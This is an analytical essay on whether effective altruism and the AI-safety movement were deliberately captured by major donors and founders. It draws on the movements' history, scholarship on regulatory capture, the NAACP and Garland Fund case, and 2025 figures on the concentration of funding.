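# Were effective altruism and the AI-safety movement deliberately captured by a few powerful people?

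## Who and what are effective altruism and the AI-safety movement?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. The AI-safety movement consists of the researchers, charities, advocates and donors who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The two overlap, but many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals, and many AI-safety researchers have no tie to EA. A few donors, founders and company leaders have paid for much of both. Critics argue that these people captured the movements, meaning that they deliberately diverted them to private purposes.

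Five different accusations travel under that charge:

- The founders of EA hid their aims, and recruited people with charity for the poor when they cared more about AI and the far future.
- The main donors control what people in both movements think, say and work on.
- Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, bought the movement.
- The founders of AI companies used the safety movement to get staff, money and a good name.
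- The movement itself took hold of government policy and public debate about AI.

The accusation about government is that the movement did the capturing, so proof that a billionaire controlled EA would not show that EA controlled a government.

The accusers also disagree about whom the movement serves. On the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified their wealth and power. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of passing more and more of their money to each other. Scharpf (2026) makes a related charge in the business press, in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*. From the other side, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, attacks a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher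 AI regulation. It is hard to see how a movement could both serve the AI companies and restrain them, unless the rules it wants happen to suit them.

### Charity for the poor

EA's best-known philosophical source is Peter Singer's 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence and Morality*. Singer argued that anyone who would ruin a suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond has the same duty to a distant child whom a donation could save. His argument doesn't settle which donation to make, a question the first EA organisations set out to answer.

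GiveWell, which evaluates charities, came first, in 2007. According to *History of effective altruism*, on the movement's own EA Forum, a group of colleagues in finance had looked for the best places to give and found that good data often did not exist. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left to do the research full time, and others in the group paid for it.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in Oxford with Bernadette Young in November 2009. Its members pledge a substantial part of their income to effective charities. Ord had calculated that about £24 could cure one person of blindness, so a professor who kept living like a student could cure some 42,000 people over a career. In the first year, 64 people joined and pledged a total of $21 million. MacAskill, who became the movement's best-known spokesman, started 80,000 Hours with Ben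 Todd in February 2011. It gives career advice and is named after the number of hours in a working life.

The two Oxford projects needed an umbrella charity so that they could hire staff. Timelines' *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the vote on its name to December 5, 2011. Seventeen people voted, choosing "Centre for Effective Altruism" over suggestions that, according to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, included the Alliance for Rational Compassion and the Big Visions Network. MacAskill later recalled that the team was just starting to see the importance of good marketing. But the voters did not expect the public to hear much about the charity, and nobody planned for its name to become the movement's. The founders chose their words for effect from early on, but this is weak evidence of a larger plan.

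Large-scale funding arrived soon afterwards. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their fortune through their foundation, Good Ventures. GiveWell announced a close partnership with Good Ventures in June 2012. Their joint venture took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, began to operate independently in 2017, and became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Karnofsky, a co-founder of both organisations, is the only person who helped build both the charity evaluator and the movement's largest grantmaker.

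### An older worry about machines

AI safety began earlier than effective altruism and separately from it. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's account, its first goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that nobody knew how to give such a system human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, which researchers now call alignment.

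From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. The posts led to the website LessWrong, and the rationalist community grew up around it, online and in the Bay Area. Its members tried to reason more clearly about everything, and they worked out much of the early case for worrying about AI. They also had a rich patron, the investor Peter Thiel, before EA had a name. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that he became a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and an enthusiastic endorser of it between 2004 and 2009.

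The academic branch was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Its initial term was three years, according to its *FHI Final Report*. It closed in April 2024, after Oxford's philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* lists Elon Musk and the European Research Council among the institute's funders.

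Much of the later argument relies on two ideas from Bostrom's work, existential risk and longtermism. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Longtermism, which got its name later, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The number of people who could live in the future connects the two ideas. Suppose ten thousand trillion people (10^16) could live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by Bostrom, estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses at least a hundred trillion potential lives. It still concluded that utilitarians should put the safety of technological progress ahead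 of its speed, because delay would lose only a small fraction of the potential lives that extinction would.

Quillette makes the standard objection that calculations of this kind can justify almost any sacrifice in the present, and that hardly any measurements exist to show whether the money did any good. A bed net has a price and a known effect on malaria, unlike a research programme on alignment. Karnofsky openly accepted something like this trade in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the funder would back work more than 90 percent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, and that this differed greatly from the principles behind GiveWell. People can worry about extinction without being longtermists, however, because it would kill everyone alive today, and some who work on such risks rest their case on that alone.

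### How they came to share people and money

Ord belonged to both communities. He co-founded Giving What We Can and was also a researcher at Bostrom's institute, and in 2020 he published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. In 2022 MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, which argues for longtermism. Years earlier, MacAskill, Ord and Bankman-Fried had all been active on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians.

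The first EA Summit, a seven-day meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, brought staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours together with staff from MIRI. Singer, Thiel, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn gave keynote speeches. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, became one of the main private funders of AI safety. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, the Centre and Bostrom's institute set up a joint body, the Global Priorities Project, in 2014.

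Grants also crossed the old boundary. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that by July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is closely associated with Tallinn, and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, a group of donor-supported funds. Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe, writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism, reported that the centre gave $75,000 to the team that rebuilt LessWrong. Boards overlap too. When 80,000 Hours became independent, its new directors included a programme associate at Open Philanthropy, the chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a deputy director of the British government's AI institute (80,000 Hours, 2025).

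Accounts differ on how much all this changed EA. Quillette describes a sweeping transformation in which AI displaced the poor as the movement's focus, while the EA Forum's history calls the change in members' opinions slight. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71 percent of respondents supported work on global poverty, and 54 percent already supported work on at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk. By 2019, 22 percent said they had moved to long-term or existential-risk causes since joining. Those causes received 34.3 percent of EA funding in 2022. That is a large change from GiveWell's early years, when it funded only global health and development, but well short of a takeover of the budget. The surveys include only people who chose to answer them and omit the views of those who left.

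### The fraudster and the company founders

Bankman-Fried came to EA as a student. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), a hostile account by a former sympathiser, begins the story with Bankman-Fried's lunch with MacAskill in 2012. He became the most famous example of "earning to give", the practice of taking a highly paid job to donate the pay, and the FTX Foundation became a significant funder of EA projects. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried, its founder, of fraud.

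Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave money to AI-safety research and in 2015 co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, with Sam Altman and others. Altman now heads OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Musk later founded a competitor. Dario Amodei, a senior researcher at OpenAI, left with colleagues including his sister, Daniela Amodei, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Dario is its chief executive and Daniela is its president.

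The Amodeis' relation to EA matters to several of the accusations, and accounts of it conflict. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Dario Amodei one of the very first effective altruists. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by eNCA, also counts him as a key early figure but adds that he now distances himself from the movement. Daniela Amodei is president of Anthropic, one of the most valuable AI companies. Her husband, Karnofsky, founded EA's main grantmaker and also works at Anthropic. After Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Puel (2026), in *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, cited a TechCrunch estimate that up to $156 billion could go from the company to philanthropy.

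### What the Centre for Effective Altruism can and cannot do

If anyone ran EA, the obvious candidate would be the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre organises the EA Global conferences and decides whom to admit. It funds and advises hundreds of local groups, moderates the EA Forum, publishes a newsletter and handles complaints about members' conduct. Since merging with Effective Altruism Funds in July 2025, it has also made grants to other organisations. It spent $21.8 million on operations that year and ended it with 66 core staff, according to *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), a progress report by its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, and chief of staff, Oscar Howie.

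The centre has no authority over other organisations such as GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and MIRI. EA has no membership roll, so the centre can turn people away from a conference but cannot expel them from the movement. The AFP report describes the centre as supporting the movement without directing it, and says that EA has no leader or spokesperson. Robinson and Howie describe a larger role in *Stewardship*, their strategy for 2025 and 2026. They reject "ownership" of EA and any right to make decisions that others must follow, but they want the centre to play "a leading role in steering, supporting and coordinating the community".

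The community also has no formal control over the centre. In early 2026 the centre was still legally a project of Effective Ventures, a British and American charity group, though it planned to leave by the middle of the year. The British charity was itself once named Centre for Effective Altruism, and its existing trustees choose new ones, according to its accounts (Effective Ventures, 2025). In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, Zach Robinson rejected the idea that the centre should match its priorities to surveys of the community. He called the community the centre's "team, not its customers".

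The centre's influence comes mainly from what it chooses to present to people. Of the main-stage content devoted to a particular cause at its 2023 conferences, 64 percent covered existential risk, 21 percent global health and development, and 15 percent animal welfare. Robinson insists that "EA is not AI safety", but expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention. The same post raised a worry about an echo chamber, because the centre consults leading figures about which causes matter, and their answers then help decide whom it invites to the next consultation. The centre devoted a 2024 conference in the Bay Area to global catastrophic risks partly because of its funder's priorities.

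Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy before he came to the centre. At first he thought AI safety was "a delusion of privileged tech bros", but he says many hours of talking with people in the community changed his mind. Open Philanthropy had given the centre over $34.7 million by August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism*, and Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had given nearly $14 million. Robinson and Howie admit that many EA organisations, including their own, never learned to raise money because they could always go to Open Philanthropy or FTX. They call reliance on a single dominant funder a huge risk to the community.

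## What would count as deliberate capture, and what would prove it?

A movement can depend on one funder without having been captured. Accusers often treat dependence as if it were capture. An invented case, changed a little at a time, helps show the difference.

Ten small groups look after a river. A rich brewer, whose brewery drains into it, supplies 70 percent of their combined budget. This is funding concentration, and we can't infer from it what the brewer wants.

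The brewer then publishes an essay arguing that the groups should test the water for lead instead of collecting litter. Some of their members read it and agree. This is influence, which everyone who argues in public hopes to have, although people read an essay more carefully when its author pays their salaries.

Later the groups stop taking samples near the brewery, though the brewer never asked them to. The groups' directors would rather not embarrass a donor, and the one chemist who kept raising the subject has left. This is capture, which means that a movement or agency is turned from its own purpose to that of a narrow interest. It would be deliberate capture if the brewer had told the directors that next year's grants depended on staying away from the drain, because someone would have intended the result and acted to bring it about.

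Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement rather than by giving them reasons. The brewer might secretly pay a laboratory to report false readings, so that the groups conclude in good faith that the drain is clean. The threat about grants is coercive but not manipulative, because the directors know what the brewer wants and why they are giving in. A brewer who lied to get the groups to test for lead, which they should have been doing anyway, would manipulate them without capturing them.

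### The standard for government agencies

Most scholarly work on capture concerns government agencies that come to serve the industries they regulate. Under the strict standard proposed in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), regulation counts as captured only if it repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. An accuser must first define the public interest specifically enough that the definition could be shown to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

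Few accusations get that far. Most offer a motive or point to someone who gained. On motive, Carpenter and Moss imagine a son whose neighbours hear him arguing bitterly with his father a few days before the father's murder. The police should investigate the son, but the argument alone isn't enough to convict him.

Gains don't prove deliberate capture either. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 theory shaped the field, advised scholars to infer a law's real aim from who won and who lost. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every policy leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. An industry can also gain from a rule by accident, or because the rule is a good one. The same is true of an AI company that has benefited from public worry about AI.

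A document that looks like a confession may prove little. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission regulating railroads under the act would satisfy the public, though its supervision would be almost entirely nominal. He added that the older the commission got, the more it would share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by an interested party. Proving capture would require evidence of what the commission went on to do.

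Carpenter and Moss admit that a standard this strict will leave some real capture unproved. Their closest example to a model case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business until it was abolished, and even there they find intent and action hard to prove. They accept this because they think capture is wrongly diagnosed far more often than it is missed. Someone who thinks rich people are good at hiding what they do might reasonably accept weaker evidence.

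The standard is hardest to meet for what James Kwak, in a chapter of the same book, calls cultural capture. Officials who deal with an industry every day may come to share the views of people in it without noticing. One would expect the same in a small movement whose donors, staff and researchers all know each other. Carpenter and Moss still call it capture only if firms deliberately set out to shape opinion for their own benefit. In the terms used here, influence without that intent could still be capture, but not deliberate capture.

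Carpenter and Moss make two other distinctions that also apply to movements. First, capture comes in degrees. The public is still better off with a weakly captured agency than with none, but would be better off abolishing or replacing a strongly captured one. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Second, activists can be captors as well as industries. Those who value safety more than the public does could shift policy toward their own preferences. Critics accuse the AI-safety movement of doing roughly this to governments.

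The public interest is harder to carry over to movements. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Movements have no statutes, so the nearest substitute is what a movement told its members and donors before the suspect money arrived. Even this is hard to apply to EA, because its stated purpose, to do the most good, doesn't name a cause. A move from malaria nets to AI research might betray that purpose or carry it out. To call the move capture, an accuser has to show that something other than evidence and argument caused it.

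### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

In her 2019 article *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis tried to prove from archives that a foundation had captured a movement. She argues that white funders turned the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil-rights organisation of its day, from fighting lynching to fighting school segregation. She defines this "movement capture" as funders using their money to press civil-rights organisations and influence their decisions. Her definition is much looser than the standard for agencies, since it could include a funder pressing a group to do more of what it already wanted, but her evidence is the kind the stricter standard requires.

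The money came from Charles Garland, a Harvard undergraduate who refused an inheritance of about $1 million in 1920. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away through what became known as the Garland Fund. Its directors were mostly labour organisers, socialists and liberal journalists (Witt 2022, *Garland’s Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History*). They also included one NAACP leader, James Weldon Johnson.

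When the Fund opened in 1922, fighting racial violence was the NAACP's top priority. The NAACP had got an anti-lynching bill through the House, though the Senate never passed it. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court sided with Black men whom an Arkansas court had condemned to death in a trial dominated by a mob. Francis sorted the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 by subject and found that racial violence got more attention than labour, education or voting in every year up to 1931.

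At first the Fund followed the NAACP's lead. Garland had told the directors not to try to control the policy of anyone they paid. Their first two grants to the NAACP, of $2,500 and $865.50, paid for publicity for the anti-lynching bill. In 1924 Johnson sent the Fund five recommendations, listing the campaign against lynching first and fairer funding for Black schools last.

In May 1929, after its treasurer, the lawyer Morris Ernst, had complained that hardly any of its projects aroused enthusiasm, the Fund's directors stopped taking applications and agreed to consider only projects that they or their committees sponsored. That October a committee of Johnson, Ernst and the journalist Lewis Gannett proposed spending about $300,000 on equal rights in schools, voting, railways and juries. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching. The NAACP could not be selective about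 donors, because before the Garland Fund none had given it $1,000 or more.

Francis relies heavily on letters from March 1930, when the committee was cutting the plan to $100,000. Morris Ernst complained to Walter White of the NAACP that White's delay in sending cost estimates was hurting their chances. White asked Johnson for advice. Johnson replied that Ernst probably wanted the "legalistic" plans included, "but you ought to make ours". White then told Ernst that the request was hazy and promised, "I will give you what you want." Two weeks later he sent a draft, adding that he had no pride of authorship. The plan that reached the board in May covered lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, but no longer covered racial violence. The board approved it by six votes to five.

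The Depression narrowed the plan further. The Fund eventually paid barely $30,000, according to Witt. In 1933 the committee cut the programme to schools and transport, and White protested. In 1934 Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, cut it to schools alone because there was not enough money for two national campaigns. Twenty years later the campaign produced *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court ruling against segregated public schools.

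Francis makes a good case that the Fund meant to choose the projects itself, that it had great leverage, and that White chafed at its demands. Her case is weaker on schools. None of the passages she quotes from the March letters mentions schools or lynching. She also finds it significant that White left education out of an earlier list of the NAACP's work, but he was answering Johnson's question about what the NAACP was doing about labour. Her source for the decision to begin with school funding is a synopsis that Johnson wrote in June 1930.

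John Fabian Witt, a legal historian at Yale, disputes the claim that the Fund captured the NAACP. He argues that the NAACP's leaders quietly used the Fund's money for an agenda they already had. *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (Ernst, 2020), a post by a legal historian who shares the treasurer's surname, summarises his exchange with Francis. Johnson's role in both organisations supports Witt's view, and so does the vote. According to *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (Witt, 2025), the directors who voted no were Communists and their sympathisers, including Baldwin, who wanted to fund rival groups. Five of the Fund's eleven voting directors opposed the plan and an NAACP leader helped write it, so it is hard to call the plan the funder's will.

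Witt also points out that the Fund spent only 3 percent of its lifetime total on the lawsuits. This doesn't answer Francis, because a small part of a donor's spending can still be the largest gift a charity has ever received. Witt mentions in passing that the NAACP's leaders believed their advertisements had sharply reduced lynching by the mid-1920s. This is more useful, because if they did believe it, they had a reason of their own to turn to other work.

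By 2025 Witt had given up the claim that the NAACP co-opted the Fund. He now describes "mutual remaking", in which the Fund put Black and labour organisations in touch and each changed the other.

One grant can't show how often this happens. In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert compared newspaper reports of protests across the civil-rights movement with records of outside funding. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture slides, summarises their findings. The protests came before the money, so the funders had not started the movement. The money went mainly to moderate organisations and "channeled" them in still more moderate directions. Yet some of it went to groups known to be militant, apparently to support them, and it did not seem to distract the movement from Black power. Francis cites a harsher account by Robert Allen, who argued in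 1969 that Ford Foundation money shifted the Congress of Racial Equality from Black power to Black capitalism.

### Five things to prove

Someone who accuses a donor or founder of deliberately capturing EA or the AI-safety movement should be able to show four things, and a fifth to add manipulation to the charge:

- A prior purpose. The movement had an aim of its own, which its early documents and members can confirm.
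- Intent. The accused wanted to turn it to some other aim. A motive for wanting this is not enough.
- Action. The accused did something about it, such as attaching a condition to a grant, dismissing someone or giving an order.
- A shift that would not otherwise have happened. The movement changed course, and the action caused an appreciable part of the change.
- Concealment. The accused hid something that would have led people to choose differently. Ordinary privacy doesn't count, and neither does an anonymous gift with no strings.

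If everything but intent is there, the movement may still have been captured, but nobody planned it.

Deliberate capture doesn't require a profit motive, since a donor can take over a movement to advance a cause they sincerely believe in. By Witt's account, the conflicts of interest on the Garland Fund's board were ideological rather than financial. An accuser who says the donor acted for money has to prove that motive too.

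The shift is usually the hardest part to prove, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the donor. The order of events helps, as it did for Jenkins and Eckert. If people changed their minds before the money came, the money didn't cause the change. Other useful evidence includes how similar groups that took no money from the donor behaved, and what grantees did after the donor left.

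On this test, the NAACP case is strong on action and intent to steer, but weaker on prior purpose, because the NAACP had always wanted equal rights in general, including in schools. The Fund changed the order of its priorities. The two scholars mainly disagree about how much of that change would have happened anyway. On concealment, Francis says that people worked behind the scenes to make education look like the NAACP's own preference. But White drafted the memorandum himself, so if it misled anyone, it misled the members and later historians. A fair verdict is that the Fund's influence was heavy-handed and arguably amounted to deliberate capture, but there is little sign that anyone manipulated the NAACP's leaders.

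Establishing even this much required an archive from each side, containing letters their writers never expected strangers to read. For living donors and founders, the nearest equivalents are lawsuits, leaks and testimony from people who have left.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence supports a charge only to the extent that it is more likely if the charge is true than if it is false. For example, all the groups in a movement might share their main donor's opinions because the donor captured them, or because the donor selected groups that already agreed. If we start with invented odds of 1 to 4 for capture, a probability of 20 percent, we update them by multiplying by the likelihood of the shared opinions under capture, divided by their likelihood under selection.

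| Evidence | Likelihood under capture | Likelihood under selection | Probability of capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees agree with their funder | 95% | 85% | about 22% |
| A letter orders a grantee to change a conclusion | 30% | 1% | about 88% |
| A search finds no such letter | 70% | 99% | about 15% |

Each row starts again from a 20 percent probability of capture, or odds of 1 to 4. Agreement multiplies the odds by only 95/85, or about 1.12, because we would expect it with or without capture. The letter multiplies them by 30, to 7.5 to 1, because innocent funders almost never write one. Most captors in the example leave no letter to find, so a search that finds nothing lowers the probability only a little.

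Even a cynic who starts out thinking deliberate capture is 50 percent likely should raise that estimate only to about 53 percent on learning that the grantees agree, but to about 97 percent on reading the letter.

Combining many pieces of weak evidence is riskier. Someone who counted ten agreeing grantees as ten independent pieces of evidence, each with the same likelihoods of 95 and 85 percent, would raise their estimate from 20 percent to about 43 percent. That would be a mistake if one donor had picked all ten for their opinions, because the tenth grantee's agreement would then add almost nothing to the first's.

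## How concentrated is the money, and who decides where it goes?

The funding for effective altruism and the funding for AI safety only partly overlap, though people often confuse the two. About half of EA's money goes to global health, and some AI-safety money comes from donors outside EA. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the largest donors to both, and AI safety depends on them more than EA does.

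### Effective altruism as a whole

EA organisations gave, or persuaded others to give, about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024. Lucas Moore (2026) made this estimate for Giving What We Can by surveying evaluators and fundraisers, and published it in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. Coefficient Giving accounted for about $1 billion. GiveWell moved another $490 million, not counting what Coefficient gave it, and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, moved $180 million. No other organisation reached $100 million. Around 86,000 people gave through these organisations, though Moore's count includes some of them twice. A small share of these donors gave much of the money.

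Coefficient spends its money differently from the rest of the movement:

| Cause | All of EA, 2025 | Coefficient | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Catastrophic risks, including AI | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Moore calls the percentages rough, but they imply that Coefficient supplied around $500 million of the roughly $600 million that went to catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. All other funders together spent about $100 million, roughly the same as in 2024, so nearly all the growth came from Coefficient. Moore had no figures for some organisations, including two AI-safety funders that would add perhaps $45 million, but these gaps don't change the result much.

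Whether AI has displaced the poor, as Quillette put it, depends on which funders are counted. Global health was still well ahead of AI across EA in 2025, with about $1 billion, but at Coefficient it was already behind. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) puts its 2024 funding for GiveWell's recommended charities at $87 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million as the amount committed that year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. This rose to $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expects it to pass $1 billion in 2026.

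Then, in July 2026, Coefficient raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. If GiveWell's other donors give what they gave in 2025, global health will get at least $1.5 billion in new commitments. Coefficient's other health grants could bring that total roughly level with the $1.85 billion or so forecast for AI safety in 2026. Not all the health money will reach charities this year, because GiveWell (2026) expects to make only about $1 billion of grants, or slightly more.

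### The AI-safety funders

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, keeps a running list of AI safety funders. The table uses the 2025 figures from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which mix published grants with estimates. The last column shows each funder's fraction of the total, squared, for the calculation below.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
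| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 71.3% | 0.509 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6.1% | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5.2% | 0.003 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | 2.6% | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 1.7% | below 0.001 |
| Future of Life Institute | $7m | 1.2% | below 0.001 |
| Manifund | $6m | 1.0% | below 0.001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1m | 0.2% | below 0.001 |
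| Total | $573m | 100% | 0.53 |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Schmidt Sciences is the foundation of former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. The Long-Term Future Fund began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. It closed in August 2026, and a new fund has replaced it.

Coefficient has led the field for years. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that it quickly became the main grantmaker after starting an AI programme in 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023. It gave more than that in 2025 alone.

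Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of squared shares. It equals 1 if a single funder pays for everything and 0.1 if ten funders pay a tenth each. AI-safety philanthropy scores 0.53 when each fund counts as a separate source. Dividing 1 by 0.53 gives 1.9, so the field is about as concentrated as one with two equal funders. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated, but those guidelines were written to protect customers from high prices, not to assess donors' influence over charities.

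All but 0.02 of the index comes from Coefficient, so the answer depends on how accurately one counts Coefficient's money and everyone else's. Coefficient's public database omits some grants, including its largest AI-safety grant ever, $160 million in 2026 to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is slightly too high, because only about 86 percent of its 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Manifund describes some of the totals in its grant database, *Trace* (2026), as best guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

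These gaps have already led to mistaken conclusions. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) added up the published grants, removed duplicates and concluded that EA's grantmaking had been falling since 2022 and that AI funding was crowding out global health. Readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to grant far more than estimated. Its compiler withdrew some of those conclusions.

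The totals also leave out most safety work that philanthropists don't pay for. AI companies and universities employ their own safety researchers, and governments run AI safety institutes. Manifund mentions a few of these contributions but doesn't count them, such as computing time worth $250 million over five years that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised for British research. A 71 percent share of philanthropy is therefore a much smaller share of all the money spent on AI safety. The 71 percent share matters most to people who want to work on the subject outside companies and governments, because they have few other places to apply.

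### How a grant gets made

The largest source of money is Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coefficient's staff advise it, and they usually find projects through their own research instead of waiting for applications. One grantmaker investigates a project and recommends an amount. Coefficient has simplified its procedure to move faster, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person there. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute.

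Good Ventures can still turn down opportunities that its adviser, Coefficient Giving, considers outstanding. Coefficient acknowledges in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that this sometimes happens, and gives some conservative groups working on AI policy as an example. Good Ventures has also withdrawn from some causes altogether. Coefficient can offer rejected projects to other donors, who make their own decisions.

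So a project can fail to get funding because the donors reject it, because the second person at Coefficient rejects it, or because no grantmaker proposes it. The last reason is probably the most common and leaves the least evidence. Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that it will keep turning down many proposals, even good ones.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives many more people a say than Coefficient's procedure does, but they don't make the final decisions. Jaan Tallinn was its only funder until 2026, when Moskovitz joined him. Twelve part-time recommenders, two of them anonymous, advised on the main 2026 round. Separately, about 40 other people can each approve fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The company that runs the process admitted in September 2026 that it had not facilitated some applications that its evaluators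 recommended. In October the fund withdrew a grant it had already announced, citing the recipient's public statements, and the funders refused to pay the remainder.

The fund also asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Its managers later said they had wrongly described this panel as able to approve or veto grants. The organisations they have named include the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, which both do AI-safety work themselves. Groups that need money from a small set of funders are in an awkward position when they advise one of those funders on other people's applications, even if they have no veto.

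A grantee can also become a grantmaker. In 2025 Coefficient awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety. BlueDot has since begun making small grants of its own, and by November 2026 it had made 1,276, worth about $9 million in total. In September 2026 Coefficient handed BlueDot its programme for people changing careers, along with a grant to support it. Someone who gets $20,000 from BlueDot to leave a job and study AI safety may never deal with Coefficient, even if Coefficient supplied the money.

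When one funder supports another, a recipient can appear to have more independent sources of money than it does. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group's principal supporters in 2025 were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a fund backed by the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Coefficient also supports the Georgetown centre, so FAR.AI's five supporters may be fewer than five independent sources, though the centre has other money and can make its own decisions.

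Moskovitz's personal giving makes such lists even harder to interpret. He is paying about $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Tallinn is paying about $34 million. Both have also put money into Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform started by Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. A charity could list Coefficient, BlueDot, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons as four funders, even though Moskovitz's money helps fund all of them.

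### From funds to donors

Tracing the money to its original donors probably lowers the Herfindahl index for 2025, because Coefficient no longer spends only Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed that year across all causes came from other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

If the same fifth of Coefficient's AI money came from other donors, Good Ventures supplied $327 million of the $573 million, or 57 percent. That share adds 0.57 squared, or about 0.33, to the index. If Coefficient's other donors were numerous and each of the remaining funds counts as one donor, the total is about 0.34, equivalent to roughly three equal donors. If all of Coefficient's AI money came from Good Ventures, the index stays at 0.53. The true figure is probably between these two, and both are high.

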